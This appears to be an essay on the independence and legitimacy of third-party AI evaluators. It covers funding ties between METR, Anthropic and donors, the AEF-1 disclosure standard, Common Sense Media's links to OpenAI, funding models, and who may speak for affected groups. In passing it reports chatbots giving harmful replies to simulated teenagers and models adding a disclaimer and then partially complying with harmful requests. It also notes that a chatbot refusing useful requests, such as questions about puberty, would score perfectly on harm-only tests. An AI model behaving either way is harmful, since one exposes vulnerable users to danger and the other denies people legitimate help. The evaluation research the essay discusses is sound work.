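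American private foundations list their investments in public annual tax returns, but these don't include shares that a donor holds personally. Open Philanthropy disclosed some personal ties when it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. It said that Holden Karnofsky, then its head, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei is its president.

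METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't cover money from investors in those companies. An Anthropic engineer couldn't give METR $100, but a foundation whose donor has invested millions in Anthropic could still fund it. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles so that they no longer profit personally. This solves only part of the problem, because a charity with Anthropic shares has more to give away when their price rises, which also benefits nonprofits that hope for its grants.

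How much this affects METR's findings is uncertain. A harsh report would threaten METR's funding only if it lowered Anthropic's value, the loss mattered to a donor, and the donor punished METR for it. Many of these donors also support work on AI safety because they fear what AI could do, so they may want METR to find problems. Losing access would be a much more immediate consequence of a harsh report.

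Donors probably have more influence over which questions evaluators study than over what they find. Open Philanthropy once invited researchers to apply for funding to improve tests of AI capabilities, arguing that the tests were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected of them. Foundations are entitled to their priorities, but if the largest funders worry mainly about catastrophe, there will be more specialists in loss of control than in chatbots that encourage eating disorders, even if all the specialists are honest.

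#### METR's record

METR's published work is the best evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research, made in a February report, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It thought Anthropic's survey about the use of its models was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR kept its access after this criticism and had greater access by October.

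The later reviews were also critical, but in both METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR's evidence suggests that this conclusion is right, and if it is, it would be unfair to fault METR for criticizing Anthropic's reasoning but accepting its conclusion. Still, the public hasn't yet seen what would happen if METR called a model too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to sell it.

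METR's independence also varies between publications. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR wasn't paid, and it disclosed the process at the top of the page, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. Jurkovic and colleagues gave more detail about their October review, saying that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and altered none of their conclusions.

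Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor. METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said nobody should think it had audited the models. It is better to judge METR as an expert critic with unusually good access. It has told the public things that Anthropic had not, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. But it can't replace an inspector whom Anthropic has no power to remove.

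### AEF-1 and its critics

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard meant to make such ties visible. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR (2025) reports that its staff also contributed to the standard, so the organizations that follow AEF-1 helped write it. This is common in young professions, but it gives outsiders a reason to read the rules closely.

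AEF-1 covers an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Its main requirements on independence are:

- The developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.
- It must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor.
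- It must disclose ownership stakes that competitors hold in it.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of the standard. For most ties short of control, it requires disclosure and leaves readers to judge how much those ties matter.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines who funds and works for the forum's 12 member organizations. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. One METR board member, for example, had been METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for the groups that assess pollution.

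The oil comparison explains why the funding looks bad, which matters because evaluators want the public to trust them, but it is weaker as evidence of bias. Several donors to these evaluators fear that AI will end civilization, and few oil investors fund environmental groups out of a similar fear about oil. The network of people who have shared employers, donors and advisers is also a concern, because developers are supposed to hire several evaluators so that the evaluators can disagree, and people with these ties may be slow to criticize each other.

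A follow-up, by Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through AEF-1 itself and finds several gaps.

#### Recent and future jobs

The checklist asks about people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished a consulting job there or is waiting for an offer can truthfully answer "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

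Bak-Coleman found that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR later worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. A co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o among other models, had consulted for OpenAI. During METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

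In that last case, METR's disclosure worked better than the standard. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own report, where METR disclosed them even though it had answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But readers shouldn't have to depend on an evaluator volunteering more than its checklist requires. Disclosure also seems insufficient for job talks. METR could have taken the person off the assessment or asked them to postpone the talks.

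#### Competitors' stakes

AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could keep assessing OpenAI. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

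A competitor's money could make an evaluator too harsh. To guard against this, American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines let people with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. Goodfire's position is more complicated because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it. Goodfire may therefore have reasons to favor either company, and readers can't assume that these reasons cancel out.

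#### Donors' stakes and family ties

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A nonprofit could complete the checklist without revealing that its main donor owns part of the company it is testing. The standard does cover shares held by an evaluator's spouse, but Bak-Coleman complains that its rules are too loose for other relatives, friends and colleagues. In an invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these ties.

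#### Future access

The evaluator in the example also worries that he won't be invited back if his report isn't flattering. Disclosure can't fix this, since every evaluator that wants to return has the same worry. Evaluators can only say that they hope to return, so readers can take that into account. The worry would go away only if the company promised access for a fixed period whatever the findings, or if a law required it.

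#### What the evaluators can answer

Evaluators can fairly reply that AEF-1 sets a minimum, as its title says, and that some of them already do more. They can add that few people understand advanced AI models unless they have worked with or near the companies that build them. A four-year ban on former employees would exclude many of the best testers. Those who left a company because they disliked its safety practices might also be the least likely to protect it.

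Their best reply, in my view as a hypothetical reader of both sides, is to depend less on trust.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people have started talking about verifying and auditing companies' safety before there are settled methods for doing so. Cotra wants companies to make evidence public so that others don't have to rely on opaque judgment. If outsiders can check the evidence, an evaluator's friendships matter less. This addresses the concern about independence well when the prompts and replies are published, but not in METR's study of Anthropic's research, for which Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence. Readers of that study have to rely on METR's judgment, so they have good reason to ask about METR's friendships.

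Bak-Coleman's complaints about recent jobs and donors' holdings would be easy to address. AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose jobs from the previous four years and any job talks, and to name major donors with known stakes in the developer or its competitors. These changes would still allow a former OpenAI employee to test ChatGPT. The forum's open letter of September 2026 already goes further than AEF-1 on evaluators' other business with a developer.

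### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media had close ties to OpenAI before testing ChatGPT for Teens. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to write AI guidelines and educational materials for parents, teachers and teenagers. They also planned to select family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store, using Common Sense Media's ratings. The announcement did not include financial terms.

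They became political allies in January 2026, when they agreed to support a single California ballot measure on children and AI instead of the separate ones each had been preparing. OpenAI reportedly committed at least $10 million to the campaign. Campaign funding is not payment for testing, but it can still create a sense of obligation, and a nonprofit that wants a law passed has a reason to keep a rich ally happy.

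Nine months later, Common Sense Media's institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The earlier ties did not prevent this severe and well-publicized judgment.

The rating doesn't prove that Common Sense Media is fully independent. Its reputation depends on parents, so it might have lost more by rating ChatGPT leniently than by offending OpenAI. It could also be independent of OpenAI but not of another company, since the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it rates. Readers could judge this better if every rating listed the institute's corporate funders, how much each gives and whether it made the product. Over several years, they could also compare its ratings of funders' products with its ratings of similar products from companies that give nothing.

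Accenture depends more on Anthropic than Common Sense Media does on OpenAI. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, decides what access it gets and supplies a product that Accenture uses widely. OpenAI could end a partnership with Common Sense Media, but it couldn't stop the test or keep parents from reading the results. A past tie to a developer is less worrying when the evaluator has another audience and other funding.

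### Other ways to pay

Refusing fees from the developer leaves the question of who should pay instead. The main alternatives solve different problems.

| Source of money | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | A developer can't reward or punish an evaluator through its fee | Companies may influence the fund and still control access |
| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor | Politics; companies that decline to join |
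| Public money | No dependence on fees or donors | Ministers can cut budgets, change priorities or stop publication |
| Philanthropy | No fees from developers | Donors' holdings and priorities; grants that end |
| Membership fees | The evaluator answers to many small payers | Too little money for large tests; members' own preferences |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 they estimated that each of the top companies would pay $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Capital spending has grown quickly since then. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined $740 billion or so in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The same rate would raise at most $370 million from those four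 companies, since not all of that spending would count.

One proposal is for an independent nonprofit to run a fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, so that AI companies don't. Industry and civil society would advise the nonprofit. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. This removes the most direct commercial pressure, but the proposal calls for the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. If the companies can stop contributing at any time, the nonprofit may be reluctant to choose evaluators that several of them dislike. Legally requiring the companies to contribute would do more to prevent this than adding another nonprofit board.

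A clearinghouse comes closer to what the economists tested in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. Because a neutral body would assign the auditors, a developer could not drop one who had criticized it. To match the Gujarat design, the clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of the tests and penalize auditors who missed obvious problems.

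Joining would be voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers expected it to take part or the law required it to. The federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. For that reason, it wants private auditors to do the technical work, but a federal clearinghouse would still decide which auditors qualified and assign their jobs. An administration that had stopped its own center from publishing could put pressure on the clearinghouse too.

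Accreditation would at least give buyers a way to tell auditors apart. Commercial firms have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors in a critique of the White House accord. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and discloses this at the top of the article. Strict accreditation could improve the work and also protect established firms from small competitors. For civil society, much would depend on whether a group could qualify for one kind of work, such as testing chatbots for teenagers, without also showing that it could assess cyberattacks.

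Governments could support these smaller groups through multi-year grants that guarantee their right to publish. A research council that ministers don't directly control would be a better source than the department that promotes the AI industry. Philanthropy is quicker and can support a group that the government dislikes, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to sustain the whole field. Several foundations with different investments would be safer than one, provided their money doesn't all come from the same donor.

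Membership fees give an advocacy group the clearest independence from developers. Consumer Reports has long relied on its members, and it buys the products it tests as an ordinary customer would. But a group charging $40 a year would need 500,000 members to raise the $20 million that the Youth AI Safety Institute spends. Members may also prefer that the group test products they use themselves rather than hiring software that rejects other people.

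A small group can test a chatbot from ordinary accounts without a $20 million budget. At that scale, it costs little to pay for its own subscriptions and refuse free credits. The group can also limit how much of its budget comes from any one donor. If it has already taken money from a company, it can ask an outside organization to test that company's product or to repeat some of the group's tests before the group publishes a rating.

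## Speaking for the people an AI system affects

A group that pays for its own subscriptions can test whatever it likes, but that doesn't entitle it to speak for anyone. Common Sense Media tests chatbots for the sake of teenagers, who did not choose it to represent them. It can publish a finding about ChatGPT without a mandate, but it would be making a larger claim if it told lawmakers what teenagers want or need.

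### Representing people who did not choose you

Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation*. For Pitkin, representing people means acting in their interest and responding to their wishes. Two formal arrangements, authorization and accountability, usually secure this. Authorization is the process, such as an election, that gives representatives their position. Accountability lets the people represented punish a representative who ignores them, usually at the next election.

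Teenagers can't vote out Common Sense Media's board, and many have probably never heard of its ratings. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points to an older meaning of accountability, which is explaining what one has done and why. Any evaluator can do that much by publishing its reasons and answering questions from the people it says it protects.

A person or group can become a representative without being elected. *The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. Each claim has five parts. For example, Common Sense Media (the maker) presents its testing institute (the subject) to parents and lawmakers (the audience) as representing vulnerable teenagers (the object). The fifth part, the referent, is the actual teenagers.

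This scheme is useful because it separates the object from the referent. The object is a portrait, and one that shows teenagers as children in danger leaves out a bored 16-year-old who wants help with chemistry. Real teenagers, the referent, can dispute the portrait, or in Saward's phrase "read back" the claim, by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they may never get the chance if lawmakers think that hearing from the group is the same as hearing from teenagers. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) sets out a related worry that unelected representatives who define their own constituency escape both the authorization and the accountability that elections are supposed to provide.

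Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes its title from a question *The Economist* asked in 2000 about the anti-poverty charity. Montanaro calls such organizations "self-appointed representatives" and thinks some of them have a good claim to the role. The World Bank consulted Oxfam on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor, who had no vote at the bank. Montanaro's earlier *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* bases the case for such representatives on the principle, common to most theories of democracy, that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it.

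Oxfam became a representative in those talks because the World Bank accepted it as one, and the poor had no part in that. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral, and it can happen to people who never asked for it. If a 15-year-old testifies at a hearing about one bad conversation with a chatbot, reporters may treat her as a spokesperson for her generation.

Another problem, Montanaro warns, is that a self-appointed group's sense of duty may shift from the people it claims to speak for to the people who fund it. Montanaro therefore insists on calling such groups representatives, because the word implies obligations to their constituency.

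Rubenstein, in *Accountability in an unequal world*, considers what to do when the people affected are too weak to punish anyone. A rejected job applicant can't penalize an employer for using a biased hiring tool, but a large consumer group can embarrass the employer in public. Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability and regards it as second best, usually worse than standard accountability. The applicant also can't penalize the consumer group if it gets the facts wrong or campaigns for a remedy that applicants don't want, which is one reason for caution.

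Outside AI, Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes to improve labor standards, in which consumers and activists pressured decision makers on behalf of workers in developing countries. In some cases the workers did not appear to welcome the resulting measures.

### Speaking for, consulting, belonging and being trusted

Organizations often treat evidence of one relationship with a group, such as having consulted it, as proof of another, such as speaking for it. OpenAI consulted teenagers before it decided how Study mode would work. The teenagers gave the company information, but OpenAI made the decision, and few people would conclude that it speaks for teenagers.

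An organization can also be made up of the people an AI system affects. Masakhane, a community of African researchers who work on African languages, comes close, although researchers are not typical speakers of any language. Consumer Reports has paying members, but a member who joined for product reviews has not authorized it to speak for rejected job applicants.

Parents may trust Common Sense Media because it has rated films for years, but that record is a better reason to listen to it about films than about chatbots. Parents read the ratings, but teenagers use the chatbot, and their interests can conflict over parental alerts. In the October test, one character, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. The testers counted a missing alert as a failure, as most parents would, but a real girl in her position might be in more danger if the alert went to her father.

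### What the affected can add to a test, and what they can't

Amara's case shows why it matters who decides what counts as a harm. People affected by a system know how its failures affect them. They can also make the scenarios more realistic, because they know how they would phrase a question and what they would leave out.

That last kind of knowledge can change which system looks better. Suppose a government is choosing between two programs that flag benefit fraud and tests each on the same 10,000 claims.

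| Invented program | Honest claimants accused | Frauds missed | Total errors | Cost if an accusation counts ten times as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 200 | 50 | 250 | 2,050 |
| B | 50 | 200 | 250 | 700 |

Both programs are 97.5% accurate, so an engineer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Claimants could explain that a false accusation may mean months without rent money, while a missed fraud costs the state one payment. If they persuade the government to count a false accusation as ten times as bad as a missed fraud, program B is clearly better.

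The claimants can't change the number of errors, and a group's flawed error rate is still wrong if the group has a million members. A test by people with no connection to those affected can be perfectly accurate about what it measures.

### The argument from affected people's knowledge

The case for involving affected people in a test is partly about fairness, but there is also an argument that it produces better tests:

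1. How much harm an AI system does depends partly on the circumstances of the people it affects.
2. Those people know things about their circumstances that outside experts don't.
3. A test is less likely to find a failure that its designers did not think to look for.
4. So experts who design a test without the affected people are likely to miss some failures that matter.

Few people would dispute that the harm an error does depends on the circumstances of the person affected. A wrong bill is a nuisance to someone with savings and a disaster to someone without. Tests also usually find only the problems their designers think to look for. Testers sometimes stumble on others, but NIST's facial recognition tests missed differences between demographic groups for years.

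The argument depends mainly on what affected people know. Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates this, though it used a simple automated calculation rather than a modern AI model. ICAAD, an advocacy group, describes how the scheme compared people's annual tax records with their fortnightly welfare payments by averaging their income over the year. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job and then properly claim benefits. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 without earnings, so the person seems to have claimed benefits while working. Anyone who had lived on casual work could have spotted the mistake at once. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

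But better consultation might not have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the launch, that the scheme did not comply with the law, and it ran until 2019 anyway. A court challenge by Victoria Legal Aid ended it.

Affected people also tend to know more about effects than causes. Dutch parents whom the tax authority accused of childcare benefit fraud knew they were innocent, but they could not see the program that had flagged them, or that it disproportionately flagged families with dual nationality. They needed people who could get access to the records. ICAAD credits the parents, along with journalists and lawyers, with bringing the scandal to light. ICAAD wants more funding for civil society and so has an interest in this version of events, but it gives the parents only part of the credit.

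The argument for involving affected people in testing requires only that they notice certain problems sooner than experts would. An expert can learn the same things by interviewing them, but that also involves them in the test. Some advocates go further and argue that only members of a group can understand its interests. Salkin points out that, if this were true, no representative could explain those interests to an outsider.

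### Disagreement, professional staff and satisfied users

Members of an affected group often disagree with one another. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave the example of a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Teenagers disagree about parental alerts, and so do parents. Such disagreement is a serious problem for a group that lobbies for a single law, but less so for an evaluator, which can test scenarios from both sides and report the results separately. For example, it could publish how often an alert reached a parent when a teenager was in danger and how often it exposed a teenager who had good reason to keep a secret.

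A second complaint is that advocacy groups employ professionals whose lives are nothing like those of the people they speak for. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than for what they are like. Montanaro argues, with some evidence, that communities may care more about whether a representative talks to them and gets results than about shared characteristics. There are also practical reasons to have professionals do the testing. It would be wrong to ask a 13-year-old with an eating disorder to spend an hour coaxing diet plans out of a chatbot. A warehouse worker who tests the software that monitors her could lose her job. Salkin argues that outsiders may justifiably stand in for people in several situations, including when taking part would burden them or risk exposing them.

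Even so, staff should consult the people they speak for. Adults can type the messages, and young people in recovery, with proper support, can say whether the messages sound right. Professionals can also take the place of people who would have spoken for themselves, especially when a hearing has only one seat left.

The hardest objection is that many users like the products their advocates condemn. Many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, and some may have nobody else to ask. A campaign that stopped chatbots from discussing mental health would take away something they value. *The Economist* argued similarly against the protesters of 2000, saying that higher labor standards might drive factories out of the countries the protesters wanted to help.

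An evaluator's finding can be right even when users are satisfied. If a chatbot omits a hotline in a quarter of crises, it does so whether or not teenagers enjoy using it, and most of them will never see the replies that went wrong. But their satisfaction should affect what the evaluator recommends. An evaluator that recommends keeping everyone under 18 off a product should have looked at what they would use instead, and asked some of them. Otherwise it has measured only the product's harms, which isn't enough to support the recommendation.

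### Who controls the test

In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues propose PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), a way to distinguish taking part in a test from controlling it.

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority is control over what the test covers and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.
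- **Access** covers the terms on which others provide those resources, such as how long they last and who can withdraw them.
- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous and fits the place it is supposed to describe.
- **Independence** is whether the evaluators can choose their targets, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of design authority. Framework authority, which matters more, is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as a harmful answer. Content authority is the power to contribute content, such as test questions.

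The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified every project and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Project | Subject | Control of design | Control of resources | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
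| Multilingual joint test | Safety in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Kenya's part in the agent test | Fraud and phishing, among others | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Uhura | Science and truthfulness, six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks, 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks, 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
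| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition, two languages | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment of tweets, five languages | African | African | High |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound, five countries | External | External | Not assessed |
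| Qhala | Critique of a health benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | AI in universities | African | None used | Analysis only |

The paper sorts the projects into three patterns. In "extractive collaboration", Africans supply data or labor for a test that others control. In "dependent innovation", they design the test but rely on resources that someone else can take away. In "constrained independence", they have at least some control over both the design and the resources, but too little money to expand or continue.

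No team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their categories also involve some judgment. They say they treat free credits from a provider as partial control and grants as full control, yet they rate IrokoBench, which used both, as externally controlled. Two of the seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, which was also involved in SAfriSenti, one of the two projects with the highest rating. Readers can check that rating because the underlying facts are public.

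"Independence" here also means freedom from whoever supplies the resources. Sunbird, a Ugandan organization, tested speech models that it had trained itself, so it isn't a third-party evaluator despite its high rating.

More encouragingly for small groups, some of this work cost little. Sunbird's study needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a Hewlett Foundation grant covered. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding and used university computers and some paid cloud services, and native speakers volunteered to label the tweets. The hospitals in Africa had no part in the Barcelona study's analysis because they lacked the specialists and the authority. Hardware was not the obstacle, since the study ran on one ordinary graphics card. However, all 12 projects depended on time-limited resources, and a group that can run one good test may not be able to repeat it when the next model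 comes out.

Respondents to a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organizations, reported similar skill shortages. Only 17% said their organizations tried to influence how AI is built, used or regulated, while about a third wanted to. A respondent in Nigeria said there were too few local experts to audit AI systems for bias, so "we cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". An organization in Jordan said it aimed to represent voices from the Arab region but faced linguistic and logistical limits. Such groups may have a strong claim to speak for the people an AI system affects but lack the means to test it.

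### Ten institutes and three joint tests

A shortage of money might explain the African results, so Adan and colleagues also examined the international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members are mostly rich. The network had published three joint tests, and the researchers recorded what each member did.

For the pilot in November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one of Meta's Llama models. The report doesn't name the other members that contributed. The network tested safety in ten languages, along with cybersecurity, in February 2025, and AI agents in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise and ran models in all three. The United States and Japan each led once and ran models once. Australia ran models twice without leading, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran models once without leading. There is no record of Canada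 or Kenya running a model in any exercise.

Kenya's role grew in the February exercise, when its staff checked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. But Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, and Kenya did not choose the models. The Kenyan staff found that models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

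By July, Kenya's institute was writing tasks as well as checking answers. It wrote ten on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and France's was the only other non-leading institute to add new tasks. This brought Kenyan risks into an international test, in line with the argument from local knowledge. But Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring guides. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's did not run models.

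This mattered because the automated scoring was unreliable. Its scores differed from human reviewers' 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which AI model did the scoring, and in most categories it did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Finding this out required people who could read those languages. Kenya's staff could help expose the problem, but there is no record that they could change the scorer and rerun their tasks.

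Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring worked worst in the languages of those with the least control over the test. The February results fit this pattern less well. Japanese had the most disagreement, at 18.9%, even though Japan had helped lead the exercise and had run its own tests. Control over a test evidently doesn't prevent bad scoring, though it may make a bad scorer easier to fix.

The paper acknowledges limits to its evidence. It relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. The reports also can't show whether Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or agreed to specialize. Canada is a rich country and did much the same work as Kenya, so poverty alone doesn't explain the division of labor.

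They propose that each participant get model access and computing power directly, and lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including how to score it. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tasks they helped build. That would have let Kenya's institute repeat the test on a newer model without asking Singapore.

Giving the institute more control would not automatically give Kenyans more control. The institute is a government body, and one Kenyan organization told CIVICUS that groups like it often face "closed-door policymaking". Fraud victims in Nairobi may have had no more say in the ten tasks than if Singapore had written them.

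### A test by speakers and a test on their behalf

Two of the 12 projects are useful to compare because both tested language models on questions meant to matter to Africans. Masakhane's researchers designed Uhura by having people translate two existing English tests into six African languages. One test covers school science, and the other checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google Research designed a test of cultural bias in medical models, using published research and World Health Organization guidelines for information about herbal remedies in ten African countries. None of its authors was affiliated with an African institution, though their affiliations don't show where they came from.

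| | Uhura | Georgia Tech and Google Research |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | African research community | American university and company |
| Source of the questions | Translated English tests | Published research on African remedies |
| Access to models | Inputs and outputs only | Included some models' internal workings |
| Tie to a developer | Free OpenAI credits; several co-authors worked there | Google Research helped to run it |

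Surprisingly, the outsiders' medical test had more African subject matter than Uhura. Uhura can show whether a model can handle a language, but a translated school science question may have little to do with what people there need from a chatbot. The medical test covered local practice, but only practice that someone had already written up. It could not have included a remedy that healers use but no journal describes, or the way a patient in a village clinic would ask about it.

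Adan and colleagues classify Uhura as African-led and the medical study as extractive. This fairly describes who was in charge, but it doesn't show which test is more accurate. The Barcelona team's ultrasound program was highly accurate on African scans after some local adjustment, although no African institution had designed or analyzed anything. Its designers could not, however, judge from Spain which errors would be hardest on a clinic with one doctor.

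Qhala, a Kenyan organization, critiqued OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, without running a model. It read the test's documentation and objected that the test neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A local group could do this kind of work with very little money, and before a developer starts advertising its score on the test.

### Checking a claim to speak for others

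Saward's later work asks whether the people concerned accept a claim under conditions in which they could reasonably judge it. Salkin thinks that those who speak for marginalized groups should consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. For a published evaluation, a reader can look for evidence of this in a few places:

- **Who the people are.** "Teenagers in treatment for eating disorders" is a claim that someone can check or dispute. "Young people" is too vague to be wrong.
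- **How the group found out what they think.** A good report gives the number of people consulted, how the group found them and who was missing. Quotations from three supportive teenagers are weak evidence.
- **What changed.** The report should be able to name a scenario, a harm or a scoring rule that is different because of what people said. If consultation began after the test was finished, it can't have improved the test.
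- **Who disagreed.** In any large group somebody will have. A report with no dissent in it probably left some out.
- **What the people can do if they object.** They might hold seats on a board, be able to withdraw their conversations or have a right to publish a reply alongside the findings.

Changes to the test are the hardest evidence of consultation to fake. A group can quickly assemble an advisory panel, but it would struggle to invent a scoring rule that it would not have thought of without the people affected. It also matters whether participants were paid, because people who would lose a day's wages to attend a workshop are less likely to come.

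A group with none of this evidence may still have run an excellent test. It should publish the results in its own name, without claiming to speak for anyone else.

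## Whether a campaigning organization can be a fair tester

A group that publishes a test may be trying to win a political argument with it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as three 13-year-olds, also runs a petition headed "ChatGPT is exploiting vulnerable users". Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU website on children's online safety, describes the group as working alongside governments to enforce laws such as the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 the group reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than its predecessor. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) notes that the group also urged EU regulators to intervene.

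Critics say a campaigning organization has a reason to choose prompts that a product will handle badly, report the worst figure and stay silent when a product does well. Bad behavior by a chatbot, unlike good behavior, helps the organization get a law passed and raise donations. But this motive doesn't show that a particular result is wrong. To show that, a critic has to find where in the test the motive changed something.

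### Choosing the question, measuring and reporting

For its 2025 test of ChatGPT, the Center for Countering Digital Hate invented a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on her weight and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. It could have invented a lonely teenager whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor, but that would not have served its campaign. The choice was one-sided, but it didn't make the results false. *Fake Friend* (2025), the full report of the test, counts 638 harmful replies out of 1,200, and the accuracy of that count doesn't depend on what else the group might have studied.

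One-sided questions can still mislead the public if everyone with money to run tests asks them. A chatbot that refused to discuss puberty, or to help with an essay on drug policy, would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful replies. Lawmakers who saw only such tests might require safeguards that block much useful help. The remedy is for other people to test whether chatbots refuse useful requests, since the original finding needs no correction.

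However, a group has to choose its prompts before it sees the replies. Suppose it gives ChatGPT 100 prompts about dieting and 20 get harmful replies. It can truthfully report a failure rate of 20%. If it drops the other 80 and announces that ChatGPT failed every time, the reported rate is false even though all 20 replies are real.

Scoring gives a partisan group more room to bias the result. In *Fake Friend*, the group's own researchers labeled the replies by hand. In the recorded conversations, they counted an answer as harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", so a lot depends on how they read "could". If 240 of the 638 replies labeled harmful were borderline and a skeptical outsider cleared them all, the rate would fall from 53% to 33%. Biased scoring could therefore have changed the headline figure substantially, but a third of the replies would still be harmful.

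The clearest signs of bias in the group's work are in how it describes its results. A heading in *Fake Friend* refers to harmful responses to "53% of prompts", but the figure is a share of replies. The group collected 20 replies to each prompt, so the harmful ones could all have come from about half the prompts or been spread across nearly all of them. The foreword calls the failures "deliberately designed features", although a test of replies can't show what OpenAI's engineers intended. The petition claims that ChatGPT has "no real safeguards", but 47% of the replies in the group's own test were not harmful, and Education Week (2025) reports that ChatGPT recommended crisis lines to the imaginary teenagers.

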